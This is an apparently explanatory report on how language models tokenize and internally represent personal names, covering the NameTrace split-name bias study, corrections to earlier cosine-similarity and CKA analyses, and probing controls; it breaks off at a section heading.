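A split name has no embedding of its own. The model looks up separate embeddings for *Emi* and *lee*, tokens that also occur in other words, and anything it has learned about Emilee has to come from combining them in later layers.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how this happens for ordinary words by splitting words that are single tokens in Llama 2 into two pieces. Near the end of the model, they compared the hidden state at the second piece with that of the whole word. For *po* + *or*, the cosine similarity to *poor* was 0.91, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. For *err* + *or*, the similarity to *error* was only 0.48.

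They then used activation patching on more than 6,000 such pairs, each combining a successful split with a failed one. When the two words shared the second piece, copying the attention output of one early layer from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the distance to the successful word. When they shared the first piece, copying that attention output closed 1%, whereas copying the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention brings information about the first piece to the position of the last, and the feed-forward part combines it with the piece already there.

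All twelve models tested worked in these two stages, but the number of layers varied. Models that encode position by rotating the attention vectors, as Llama does, needed 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, needed 5 to 10. Comparing Emily with Emilee in an early layer of the second type of model therefore means comparing a complete word with one whose tokens the model has only partly combined.

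The model can also fail to assemble the pieces into a word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested words that the tokenizer normally splits. They copied the hidden state of each word's last piece into a prompt that asked Llama 2 to repeat the word. Llama 2 failed on about 23% of the words, whichever layer the hidden state came from. If a rare name is among these failures, the model may have little information about the name beyond its separate pieces. Busigin and Pinter leave the question open for names, because their method compares a split word with its unsplit form, and a name that the tokenizer normally splits has no unsplit form.

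### Which names current tokenizers keep whole

The most extensive study of split names is NameTrace, which Nayeem and Rafiei released in September 2026. It first runs 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register and state baby-name records through the tokenizers of 12 models. Only 23,095 names (4.6%) are a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 (0.8%) are a single token in all 12. The number of single-token names ranges from 4,998 for DeepSeek to 20,020 for Aya.

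These totals are generous because they count a name as whole if any of eight variants of it, with different capitalisation and with or without a space in front, is a single token. Mark and Grace can therefore count because they are also ordinary words. In running text a name normally has a capital letter and follows a space, and in that form GPT-5's tokenizer has 6,769 single-token names instead of 13,575. Some of the 12 tokenizers are also identical, which leaves eight distinct patterns.

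To compare groups, Nayeem and Rafiei narrowed the list to 7,469 fairly common names, each with at least 70% of its bearers in one racial or ethnic group and at least 70% of one sex. At least one tokenizer has a single token for 64.8% of the names associated with White men, against 12.1% of those associated with Black women. A logistic regression separates the contributions of frequency, length and group:

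| Comparison | Odds ratio for being a single token in at least one tokenizer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Male against female names | 3.36 | 2.98 to 3.78 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander against White names | 1.55 | 1.26 to 1.91 |
| Hispanic against White names | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.55 |
| Black against White names | 0.42 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Log frequency higher by one standard deviation | 2.94 | 2.74 to 3.15 |
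| Length greater by one standard deviation | 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.55 |

An odds ratio of 3.36 means that if a woman's name has a 25% chance of being a single token (odds of 1 to 3), a man's name of the same frequency, length and ethnic group has a 53% chance (odds of 1.12 to 1).

BPE and WordPiece use only counts of strings and have no information about sex or ethnicity. In the regression, a name's frequency is the number of people in the records who have it. The remaining group differences probably arise because some names occur in text more often than their number of bearers would suggest. This is likely true of men's names, since books and news reports have long mentioned men more often than women. The figure for Asian names also fits this explanation, because they have relatively few bearers in Florida but are common in text from the rest of the world.

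Even when a name is a single token in every model, its embedding differs between models. Nayeem and Rafiei compared how 7,460 single-token names are arranged relative to one another in the embedding tables of 17 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.69 between models of the same family, such as two sizes of Gemma, and 0.54 between models of different families.

### Matched pairs and a score from a middle layer

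The rest of NameTrace asks whether the difference between single-token and split names is still visible deeper in the model. Nayeem and Rafiei formed 200 pairs of names, 25 in each of eight groups defined by ethnicity and gender. In every pair, one name is a single token in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B, and the other has two or three tokens in all three. Within each group they calculated

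mismatch = |difference in log count| + 0.25 × |difference in length| + 1.5 × |difference in race share| + 1.5 × |difference in gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

and kept the pairs with the lowest values. "Race share" is the proportion of a name's bearers who belong to the group. The formula leaves out the age a name suggests, whether it has famous bearers and whether it is also an ordinary word, and the two names in a pair can differ in any of these.

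The prompts describe a candidate for a fellowship, a candidate for a software internship, a patient or a loan applicant. Each has three versions, with strong, borderline and weak evidence. Only the name changes, and the text ends with "In one adjective, Emily seems". Nayeem and Rafiei take the hidden state at this point in a middle layer and convert it into probabilities for a short list of adjectives, in effect treating that layer as the last one. The score of a name is

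S(name) = Σ P(adjective | name) × w(adjective)

The weight w measures how strongly an adjective counts for or against the quality in question, on a scale from −5 to 5. It comes from SentiWordNet, a dictionary of sentiment values. For the fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94, "weak" −0.89 and "lacking" −3.13. For the patient, the signs are reversed, so "worried" and "ill" count as positive and a higher score means greater medical concern.

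As an invented example with only these four adjectives, suppose the probabilities for Emily are 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, and those for Emilee 0.28, 0.40, 0.21 and 0.11. Then

S(Emily) = 0.30 × 5.00 + 0.40 × 0.94 − 0.20 × 0.89 − 0.10 × 3.13 = 1.385

S(Emilee) = 0.28 × 5.00 + 0.40 × 0.94 − 0.21 × 0.89 − 0.11 × 3.13 = 1.245

Moving two percentage points of probability from the favourable adjectives to the unfavourable ones produces a gap of 0.140, which is about the size of the average fellowship gap in the study.

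### The gaps on four tasks

Nayeem and Rafiei used half of the pairs to choose the adjectives and, for each model, the layer with the strongest signal across the tasks. The table gives the average gap (single-token name minus split name) on the other 100 pairs.

| Task | Three models together | Qwen | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship: promise | 0.131 | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
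| Internship: competence | 0.072 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Patient: medical concern | 0.059 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Loan: trustworthiness | 0.051 | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 |

The combined gaps are all positive, with confidence intervals well above zero, but more than 90% of each comes from Qwen. Llama's gaps are positive but small. Ministral's are close to zero, and its loan gap is negative. The sizes are hard to compare between models because the score also depends on how strongly a middle layer favours adjectives in general.

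In Qwen and Llama, single-token names score higher on average than split names at all three levels of evidence on every task. If the models were only applying the evidence more firmly to single-token names, weak fellowship applications would be expected to lower those names' scores relative to split ones. A higher score is also not always a better impression, since in the medical task it means that words such as "worried" and "ill" are more probable.

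With the three models combined, the gap is positive in each of the eight demographic groups. In the fellowship task, it is larger for women's names than for men's (0.188 against 0.058). Among ethnic groups, it is largest for Black names on all four tasks. Each comparison is between two names from the same group, so differences in average treatment between groups can't produce these gaps.

The choice of layer strongly affects the result. In an extension to eight models, with slightly different adjectives and fewer pairs, Nayeem and Rafiei read Qwen3-4B at layer 30 instead of layer 18. The medical gap rose from 0.170 to 0.984, and the loan gap fell from 0.154 to −0.070. Across the eight models, 23 of the 32 average gaps were positive, most consistently for the fellowship. When they repeated the main experiment with three models of about 8 billion parameters each, the fellowship gap fell to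 0.013 and the medical gap rose to 0.160.

### What transfers to unseen names

Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether the gap in one set of names predicts the gap in another. For each model, task and level of evidence, they subtracted the average gap of the first 100 pairs from the gaps of the other 100. The remaining gap was 0.004 for the fellowship, 0.008 for the internship, −0.007 for the patient and 0.014 for the loan. Across the 36 combinations, the average gaps of the two sets had a correlation of 0.992.

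Part of this correlation comes from the large difference in scale between Qwen and the other models. To check whether that difference explained all of it, Nayeem and Rafiei shuffled the averages among tasks and evidence levels within each model. The typical error rose from 0.009 to 0.036, so the averages carry information about the particular task.

This makes it unlikely that a few unusual names produced the gaps, but it doesn't make it possible to predict the gap for a new pair such as Emily and Emilee. Subtracting an average shifts all pairs by the same amount and doesn't change the spread among them, so the confidence interval for the fellowship gap is equally wide before and after. Transfer also doesn't help identify the cause. Both sets come from the same matching procedure, so if single-token names are more familiar from pretraining in the first set, they will be in the second as well.

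### Editing the hidden state of a name

The score shows that a difference is present in a middle layer. To find out whether later layers use information of this kind, Nayeem and Rafiei changed it. They constructed a direction d from the hidden states of favourable and unfavourable adjectives, such as those for high and low competence. The model then had to choose between the two names of a pair, with identical evidence for both and only one place to award. At the positions of the names, they set

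h′(single-token name) = h + αd

h′(split name) = h − αd

where α is the size of the edit. They also ran the reverse edit, with the signs exchanged, and measured how much the probability of choosing the single-token name differed between the two. The order of the names was balanced, so a general preference for option A could not produce the result.

The difference in probability between the forward and reverse edits was 0.153 for Qwen, 0.155 for Llama and 0.094 for Ministral. A difference of 0.15 could mean a probability of 0.575 after the forward edit and 0.425 after the reverse. The choice moved in the expected direction for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama, and for 195 of 200 in Ministral. The edits used a separately constructed set of pairs.

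Any large enough change to a hidden state might disturb the choice, so the experiment had three controls. One used a direction from a different task, one shuffled which adjectives counted as favourable, and one used random directions. In Qwen and Llama, the real direction had a larger effect than all three. In Ministral, its effect was less distinct from the controls at layer 10, where the score had been read, but larger than all of them at layer 8, with a difference of 0.142.

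These results are good evidence that the models can use the direction, because an edit along it at the name's position affects a later decision. But they do not show that splitting a name caused the original gap. The researchers derived the direction from adjectives, not from the difference between single-token and split names, and they chose the size of the edit. The same edit could presumably tilt a choice between two single-token names. They also edited the model at the name but measured the gap at the word "seems".

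The models' results fit this distinction. Qwen's fellowship gap is 14 times Llama's, yet the edit has nearly the same effect in both. Ministral has almost no gap, and the edit still works. To link the two findings, one would have to remove the natural difference between single-token and split names along this direction, then check whether a difference in the model's choices disappears.

### From the middle layer to the output

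The gap in the middle layer does not reliably reach the output. Nayeem and Rafiei calculated the same score from the final layer, which determines the adjective the model would actually write:

| Task | Middle layer | Output | 95% interval at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship: promise | 0.131 | −0.027 | −0.066 to 0.008 |
| Internship: competence | 0.072 | −0.100 | −0.150 to −0.060 |
| Patient: medical concern | 0.059 | −0.213 | −0.278 to −0.150 |
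| Loan: trustworthiness | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.052 to 0.111 |

At the output, the fellowship gap is no longer distinguishable from zero. The internship and patient gaps have reversed, so split names now score higher. Only the loan gap keeps its direction. The pattern is the same in the extension to eight models, where 23 of 32 average gaps are positive in the middle layers but only 10 are positive at the output. For the internship, these models' next-word probabilities slightly favour split names, although the middle-layer results alone would suggest a disadvantage.

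Further training can also change the gap. Nayeem and Rafiei compared base models with versions that had received instruction tuning or similar training. Both versions of a model use the same tokenizer, so they split Emilee into the same pieces. Llama hardly changed, with its fellowship gap going from 0.026 to 0.023. In Qwen, the medical gap fell from a very large 1.539 to slightly below zero, while the fellowship gap rose from almost zero to 0.326. In Gemma-3-4B, the largest gap was for the fellowship before the further training and for the loan afterward.

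Both versions of a model use the same tokenizer, so the split alone cannot determine the size or even the sign of the gap. But in Qwen and Gemma the layer also changes between versions, because Nayeem and Rafiei chose it separately for each one (layers 32 and 18 for Qwen, 2 and 25 for Gemma). Only Llama was read at the same layer in both versions, and its gaps changed least. In the main experiment, Llama and Ministral are base models while Qwen is further trained, so some of the difference between the three could come from training rather than architecture.

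### Separating the split from familiarity

Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge the main limitation of their study, which is that they could not observe how often each name occurred in pretraining. They therefore treat splitting as a predictor of the gap, not as its isolated cause. Matching names by number of bearers does not solve this problem. Emily may be a single token because it occurs more often in text than another name with equally many bearers, and a model has more opportunity to learn associations with a name that appears more often in its training data.

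Lesci and colleagues avoided this problem for words in general. They ran the BPE algorithm past the vocabulary size to see which strings would have become tokens next. Strings just before and just after the cutoff are about equally frequent, so a sudden jump there in the probability the model gives them must come from being a single token. In a model with 57 million parameters, being a single token made a string about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million, it made a string about 2.7 times as probable.

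These factors describe how well a model predicts a string, not how it judges a person with that name. The design could still work for names if researchers compared those that just made it into the vocabulary with those that just missed it. They would probably have to train their own tokenizer and model, because developers seldom publish the ranking beyond the cutoff. There may also be few names close to the cutoff.

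An easier test would keep the name and change only the split, giving the model *Emily* once as its usual token and once as *Emi* and *ly*. The name's frequency, spelling and demographic association would stay the same. Models handle such input fairly well. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that versions of Llama 3.1 recognise words in an unusual split, although they can't reliably detect whether the words are misspelled. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) likewise notes that hidden states can recover the usual word from single letters, but that the split still makes some difference. The test would not exactly match Emilee's case, because Emilee was split throughout the model's training and Emily almost never was. Any difference between the answers for the two forms of Emily could therefore come partly from the unfamiliar input.

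## Measuring how similar name embeddings are from layer to layer

Tokenizers often split rare and common names into different numbers of tokens, and the hidden states computed from those tokens may also differ. Two studies compared these hidden states layer by layer. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, examined pretrained models, and Jeoung and colleagues examined GPT-2 after task fine-tuning. Both concluded that models contextualise rare names less than common ones, meaning that a rare name's representation adapts less to the surrounding text. Wolfe and Caliskan drew this conclusion after finding the vectors of rare names unusually similar, whereas Jeoung and colleagues drew it after finding them unusually dissimilar.

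### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose hidden states had two entries instead of 768, with (3, 4) for Alice and (4, 3) for James. Both vectors have length 5, so

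cos(Alice, James) = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96

Doubling James's vector to (8, 6) changes nothing, because the measure ignores length.

Whether 0.96 is high depends on the layer. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that randomly chosen words in GPT-2 have an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, rising to almost 1 in the last layer. If two random words have a similarity of 0.99, then 0.95 between two occurrences of the same word is low. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average for random words in the same layer. This correction matters when comparing layers, but it doesn't change the gap between common and rare names within a layer, since both values fall by the same amount.

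A few very large entries can also dominate the measure. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but without the first entry it would be 0. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that three of the 768 entries contribute 97% of the average similarity between random tokens in GPT-2's last layer. Similarities computed from the other 765 explained only 23% of the variation in the original similarities. They recommend standardising each entry by subtracting its mean over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. Neither study of names describes doing this, so a gap that either reports in a late layer could come from a handful of entries.

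### Centered kernel alignment

Cosine similarity compares vectors entry by entry, which makes little sense across layers or models whose entries have no common meaning. For such cases Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). It compares two matrices, X and Y. Each row of X is the vector for one example, such as a sentence, and Y has the vectors for the same examples in another layer or model. After subtracting each column's mean,

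CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Here Xᵀ is the transpose of X, which is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The CKA formula compares two tables, one for each layer. Each table contains the dot product of every pair of examples, which shows which examples are alike in that layer. *SOTAlign* (2026) proves that CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each written out as one long vector.

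Suppose three sentences have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0) in one layer, and (0, 2), (0, −2) and (0, 0) in the next. The first sentence's two vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. But in both layers the first two sentences are opposites and the third lies halfway between them, so CKA is 1. Rotating all of a layer's vectors together, or multiplying them by the same number, does not change CKA. This makes it useful for comparing networks, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts it among the most widely used measures for that purpose. CKA requires both matrices to have the same examples in the same order. It also requires more than one example, because centring a matrix with a single row leaves only zeros.

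### One name in a thousand contexts

Wolfe and Caliskan wanted to know how much a name's hidden state varies with its context. They collected 1,000 passages from Reddit containing the name Taylor, which is about equally common for women and men, and left out references to celebrities such as Taylor Swift. They put each of 3,757 first names into the same passages, so that "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week". Because every name appeared in the same contexts, differences in variation between names could not come from what people write about people with those names.

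For each name they calculated its self-similarity, a measure they took from Ethayarajh:

self-similarity = [1 / (n² − n)] × Σ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

where hᵢ is the hidden state of the name in context i and n is 1,000. A value of 1 means that the context has no effect on the direction of the vector. They compared this with how often the name occurs in the model's pretraining text, or in a reconstruction of it where the original was unavailable. Jeoung and colleagues instead counted people with the name.

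The table gives the rank correlation between frequency and self-similarity in four pretrained models. The "semantic" layer is the one whose word vectors best matched human ratings of how pleasant words are.

| Layer | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.688 | −0.703 | −0.523 | −0.763 |
| Second | −0.683 | −0.681 | −0.574 | −0.732 |
| Semantic | −0.693 | −0.633 | −0.573 | −0.698 |
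| Last | −0.598 | −0.640 | −0.573 | −0.649 |

The rarer a name is, the less its vector changes from one context to another. The correlations are strong and consistent, although two of the T5 figures are the same measurement because T5's semantic layer is also the last layer examined.

Splitting names into several tokens may account for part of the pattern. In GPT-2, the correlation between a name's frequency and whether it is a single token is 0.772. The average self-similarity in the last layer is 0.974 for split names and 0.810 for single-token names. Wolfe and Caliskan represented a split name by joining the vectors of its pieces end to end. In *Emilee*, the piece *lee* always comes directly after *Emi*, so part of its context is the same in all 1,000 passages, and that alone could make its vector vary less. A correlation calculated only for single-token names would separate the two explanations,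 but Wolfe and Caliskan don't report one.

The pattern is also not specific to names. Ethayarajh found that "the", "of" and "to" have among the lowest self-similarities of all words, and attributed this to the variety of contexts they appear in. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that cosines between BERT's vectors understate how similar people judge frequent words to be, even after controlling for multiple meanings. A common name probably has a low self-similarity for much the same reasons as other common words. The consequences are still unequal, because names associated with women and minorities are rarer in the training text. In the reconstruction of GPT-2's text, the median White male name occurs 13,593 times and the median Hispanic female name 679 times.

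### What the erratum removed

A high self-similarity doesn't show why a name's embedding varies so little. Wolfe and Caliskan considered two explanations. The name could be underfit, meaning the model has learned little about it and passes its token embedding on almost unchanged. Or it could be overfit, meaning the model changes the embedding a lot but always into nearly the same vector, one suited to the few contexts in which the name appeared during training.

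To decide between them, Wolfe and Caliskan used CKA to compare each name's hidden states with its initial embedding. Rare names seemed to have moved further away. The correlation between a name's frequency and its similarity to the initial embedding reached 0.702 in BERT's semantic layer. They concluded that rare names are overfit.

This result came from a programming error. Wolfe reported in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (November 2022) that the code had transposed the matrices before calculating CKA. In the corrected analysis, name frequency did not correlate significantly with similarity between layers in the models studied.

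For a single-token name, the correct BERT matrix has 1,000 rows, one for each context, and 768 columns. The transposition made the calculation treat the 768 hidden-state entries as examples and the contexts as neurons. The calculation then multiplied hidden states from one layer directly with those from the other, so the result depended on whether the vectors had large values in the same positions, rather than on whether contexts that were alike in one layer were also alike in the other.

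Without this result, there is no evidence that models process rare names more than common ones, and so no reason to favor overfitting over underfitting as an explanation. The paper's abstract in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language processing, still contains the 0.702 figure and Wolfe and Caliskan's conclusion about overfitting.

The corrected result also doesn't show that rare and common names move equally far, because CKA compares patterns across examples and is poorly suited to measuring how far a single vector has moved. A name's token embeddings are the same in all 1,000 contexts, so their matrix has 1,000 identical rows. Centring turns these rows into zeros, and CKA becomes 0 divided by 0. Adding the position vectors of BERT and GPT-2 avoids the division by zero, but then the rows differ only because of where the name appears in the passage.

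The erratum doesn't affect the correlation between frequency and self-similarity, because that correlation doesn't use CKA. It also doesn't affect the findings about which groups have rare or split names, or the test of whether rarer minority names are closer to unpleasant words. The evidence from that test was already mixed, however. In BERT, the correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.492 with one list of words and −0.021 with a shorter list.

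Overfitting normally means that a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. Showing that a model overfits to names would require comparing its predictions in contexts it saw during training with its predictions in unfamiliar ones, but self-similarity does not involve predictions.

### Different names in fine-tuned GPT-2

Jeoung and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Social IQa and compared its embeddings of common and rare names. At each layer, they calculated the average cosine similarity among common names, among rare names, and between the two groups. The similarities in their graph range from about 0.96 to 1. They are lowest in the first two layers and rise in the middle ones. In the last layer, rare names are less similar to one another than common names are.

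Jeoung and colleagues interpret this as higher variability and as a sign that the model contextualises rare names less. They think it partly explains their main result, that the fine-tuned model's answers were more scattered for rare names. The vectors for rare names are similarly scattered, but Jeoung and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and report no significance test for the gap. They also do not show the same curves for GPT-2 before fine-tuning, so the gap may be left over from pretraining.

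Jeoung and colleagues describe their cosine measure as the self-similarity that Wolfe and Caliskan studied. The formula is nearly identical, but Jeoung and colleagues compared different names with one another, whereas Wolfe and Caliskan compared one name with itself across contexts. This difference explains how both could conclude that models contextualise rare names less. High similarity across contexts means that context had little effect on the name's embedding. Similarity between names doesn't measure that effect, because two names can be far apart whether or not the model adapts them to the text.

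Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose again that hidden states have only two entries, and describe each by the angle at which it points:

| Name | Context 1 | Context 2 | Similarity across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary (common) | 10° | 50° | cos 40° = 0.77 |
| James (common) | 20° | 60° | cos 40° = 0.77 |
| Andrine (rare) | 0° | 10° | cos 10° = 0.98 |
| Windfield (rare) | 60° | 70° | cos 10° = 0.98 |

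In either context, Mary and James are 10° apart (a similarity of 0.98), and Andrine and Windfield are 60° apart (0.50). Between contexts, the embeddings of the two common names move a long way but stay close together, while those of the two rare names barely move and stay far apart. Each rare name is therefore more similar to itself across contexts than a common name is, as Wolfe and Caliskan found, and rare names are less similar to one another, as Jeoung and colleagues found.

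The two studies therefore neither contradict nor confirm each other. Testing whether fine-tuned GPT-2 contextualises rare names less would require putting each name into many Social IQa templates and calculating how similar its embeddings are across them.

### The CKA formula as printed

Jeoung and colleagues also report CKA and present its agreement with cosine similarity as a sign that the trends are robust. They print the formula as

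‖xⱼᵀxᵢ‖²_F / (‖xᵢᵀxᵢ‖_F ‖xⱼᵀxⱼ‖_F)

and define xᵢ and xⱼ as two randomly selected name embeddings. In the version by Kornblith and colleagues, matrices with many examples stand in these places. If xᵢ and xⱼ are single columns of 768 numbers, each product in the formula is a single number, and the expression becomes

(xᵢ · xⱼ)² / (‖xᵢ‖² ‖xⱼ‖²) = cos²(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For Alice and James in the earlier example, it gives 0.96² = 0.92.

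A squared cosine can't independently support a cosine, because a pair of names with a higher positive cosine than another always has a higher square too. Close to 1, squaring roughly doubles the distance from 1, so the two curves should have nearly the same shape, with about twice the spread in the squared one. This fits Jeoung and colleagues' description of similar trends with different magnitudes. It also fits the scales of their graphs, which start at about 0.96 for cosine and 0.92 for CKA.

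The formula can be read in other ways. If the embeddings are rows instead of columns, the numerator always equals the denominator and the result is 1 for any two names. The published curves vary, which rules this out. Jeoung and colleagues could also have used full matrices, for example with one row per template, filled with Mary in one matrix and with Andrine in the other. That would be a proper use of CKA, testing whether the model represents the same similarities among the questions whichever name they contain, and agreement with the cosine would then be informative. But their description mentions only pairs of embeddings, so the two graphs are best treated as one piece of evidence.

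### Which vector represents a split name

GPT-2's tokenizer keeps Mary, Elizabeth, James and Robert whole, but it splits Andrine into *And* and *rine*, Navajo into *Nav* and *ajo*, and Windfield into *Wind* and *field*. Jeoung and colleagues don't specify how they obtained one vector for a split name. They probably used the first piece's vector, the last piece's vector or an average. Wolfe and Caliskan concatenated the pieces' vectors, but this gives a split name more dimensions than a single-token name, so the cosine similarity between the two can't be computed.

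Averaging the embeddings of a name's pieces can give the opposite result from using only the first piece. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, tested both methods on country names in BERT. When they averaged the pieces, names split into several tokens were more similar to one another than single-token names were (0.668 against 0.628). When they used only the first piece, split names were less similar (0.589 against 0.625).

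Averaging token vectors raises the similarity between names because it keeps what the tokens share and partly cancels what is particular to each. Suppose every token's vector consists of a shared part of length 2 and an individual part of length 1, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. Two single-token names then have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.80. If each name is instead the average of two tokens, its individual part shrinks to a length of 0.71 and the cosine rises to 4/4.5 = 0.89, even though the tokens are as different from one another as before.

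The first piece has a different problem. A position in GPT-2 can't use information from later positions, so at *And* or *Wind* the model has no information that a name has started. Comparing Andrine with Windfield would then mean comparing the ordinary words "and" and "wind", while Mary and James would be compared as names. In one of the templates, the name is the first word, so the first piece of that mention has no preceding context.

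The problem is worse in the last layer. In pretraining, GPT-2 uses its final hidden state at each position to predict the next token. Wolfe and Caliskan cite earlier work showing that models trained this way lose information about the current token as they predict the next one, which makes the top layer a poor place to study a name. Many tokens could follow *Wind*, while a verb or a surname is likely to follow *Mary*. If Jeoung and colleagues used the first piece, this difference could produce the gap they found in the last layer even if the model does not represent people with rare names differently.

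Pooling plays no role for the single-token countries in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The rarest tenth of these had an average similarity of 0.610 to one another, and the most frequent tenth had 0.582. Rare names were slightly more alike, the reverse of the result for first names in GPT-2. The relationship with frequency also held when all countries appeared in identical sentences, although it explained only 9% of the variation in average similarity. These results make it doubtful that rarity by itself makes names less similar, although they come from countries in BERT rather than people in fine-tuned GPT-2.

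A better test would place only single-token names of different frequencies in the same templates, standardise the hidden states and compare GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning. The matched pairs in NameTrace, in which one name is a single token and the other is split, would suit a complementary test of the effect of splitting.

### From different vectors to different answers

Similarity measures can show that a model represents two names, or two groups of names, differently, but not whether the difference affects the answer, because that depends on what later layers do with it. In the earlier example, Alice is (3, 4) and James is (4, 3), and their cosine similarity is 0.96. If a later step calculates a score by subtracting the second entry from the first, Alice gets −1 and James gets 1, which could be enough to change the answer. If the step adds the entries instead, both get 7.

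Timkey and van Schijndel found this mismatch in real models. They set individual entries of the hidden state to zero in the last four layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. The entries that dominated cosine similarity did not have a similarly large effect on the predictions. CKA has a similar weakness, since researchers have made it very high or very low for a network without changing the network's behavior much.

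The last-layer gap that Jeoung and colleagues found in GPT-2 can't have caused the scattered answers when the output layer uses the hidden state at a different position from the name's, as it usually does. No attention step follows the last layer, so the name's last hidden state can't affect the answer in that case. The gap could be a by-product of differences in earlier layers, where attention can still carry information about the name to the position that determines the score.

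Their data would allow a first check of this. If differences in the hidden states contribute to the scatter, names whose vectors are unusual in the early or middle layers should also receive unusual answers. Even a clear match would not establish the cause, because a name's rarity could produce both.

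## Probes that read information from a name's hidden state

Cosine similarity can show that two names differ inside a model, but not which properties they differ in. A probe tests whether a particular property, such as the gender of most people with a name, can be predicted from the name's hidden state. If the probe predicts the right label for names it wasn't trained on, the hidden states contain information that correlates with that property.

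### Training a probe on names

For a property with two values, the probe is usually a logistic regression, which turns a hidden state h into a probability:

P(female) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels, while the language model stays unchanged. The probe is linear because it classifies each name by which side of a flat boundary the name's hidden state falls on.

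The researcher first chooses a layer and a token position. A name's last token is the first position where GPT-2 or Llama has processed the whole name. The hidden state at a later mention also reflects the text in between. Probing the last position of the prompt shows what information has reached the point where the model computes its answer.

The surrounding sentence also affects a name's hidden state. In a story about a nurse, a name may look more female than it would elsewhere. To reduce this effect, researchers put each name into the same set of sentences and average its hidden states over them.

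Finally, the researcher sets aside some names for testing and keeps every sentence containing them out of the training data. If Alice appears in both training and test sentences, the probe can do well just by recognising Alice. Memorising names is easy because hidden states have so many entries (4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1). With a few hundred training names, some choice of w will almost always classify all of them correctly, even if the labels are random.

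### Random labels and other controls

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the standard check for memorisation. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model older than BERT. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it occurs. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. The measure of interest is

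selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task, but it also learns the meaningless labels almost as well as the real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer. Names could also be easier to identify from early layers, which would raise a probe's accuracy there.

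Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on random labels only for words it saw in training. If the researcher holds out whole names, any probe should therefore score at chance on the random-label control. The control can still expose a mistake in the procedure, such as a name that appears in both the training and test sets, but holding out names already prevents memorisation from raising test accuracy.

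A probe could still rely on a shortcut that works for both the training names and unseen names. Many women's names in English end in *a*, so a probe could detect a final *a* instead of an association with women.

Barez and colleagues still recommend control tasks in their November 2026 survey, and other recent work adds controls for particular shortcuts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that receives only short character sequences from the text, and leaves entire types of scenario out of training. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among hidden states at the same position, so that position alone can't explain a probe's success. A study of names could likewise try to predict gender from spelling alone, and shuffle labels only among names with the same number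 of tokens and similar frequency.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind selectivity that accuracy on a control task depends only on the probe and not on the hidden states. One probing method in the paper reached 74% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels. It would rank as the worst method in the comparison by selectivity, although another test ranked it as the best.

Random labels are also less useful when the researcher doesn't train a probe on the names. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) discusses directions built from a separate set of contrasting examples. Such a direction can't have memorised the examples it later scores, so comparing it with a random direction is more informative.

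### A gender direction built without names

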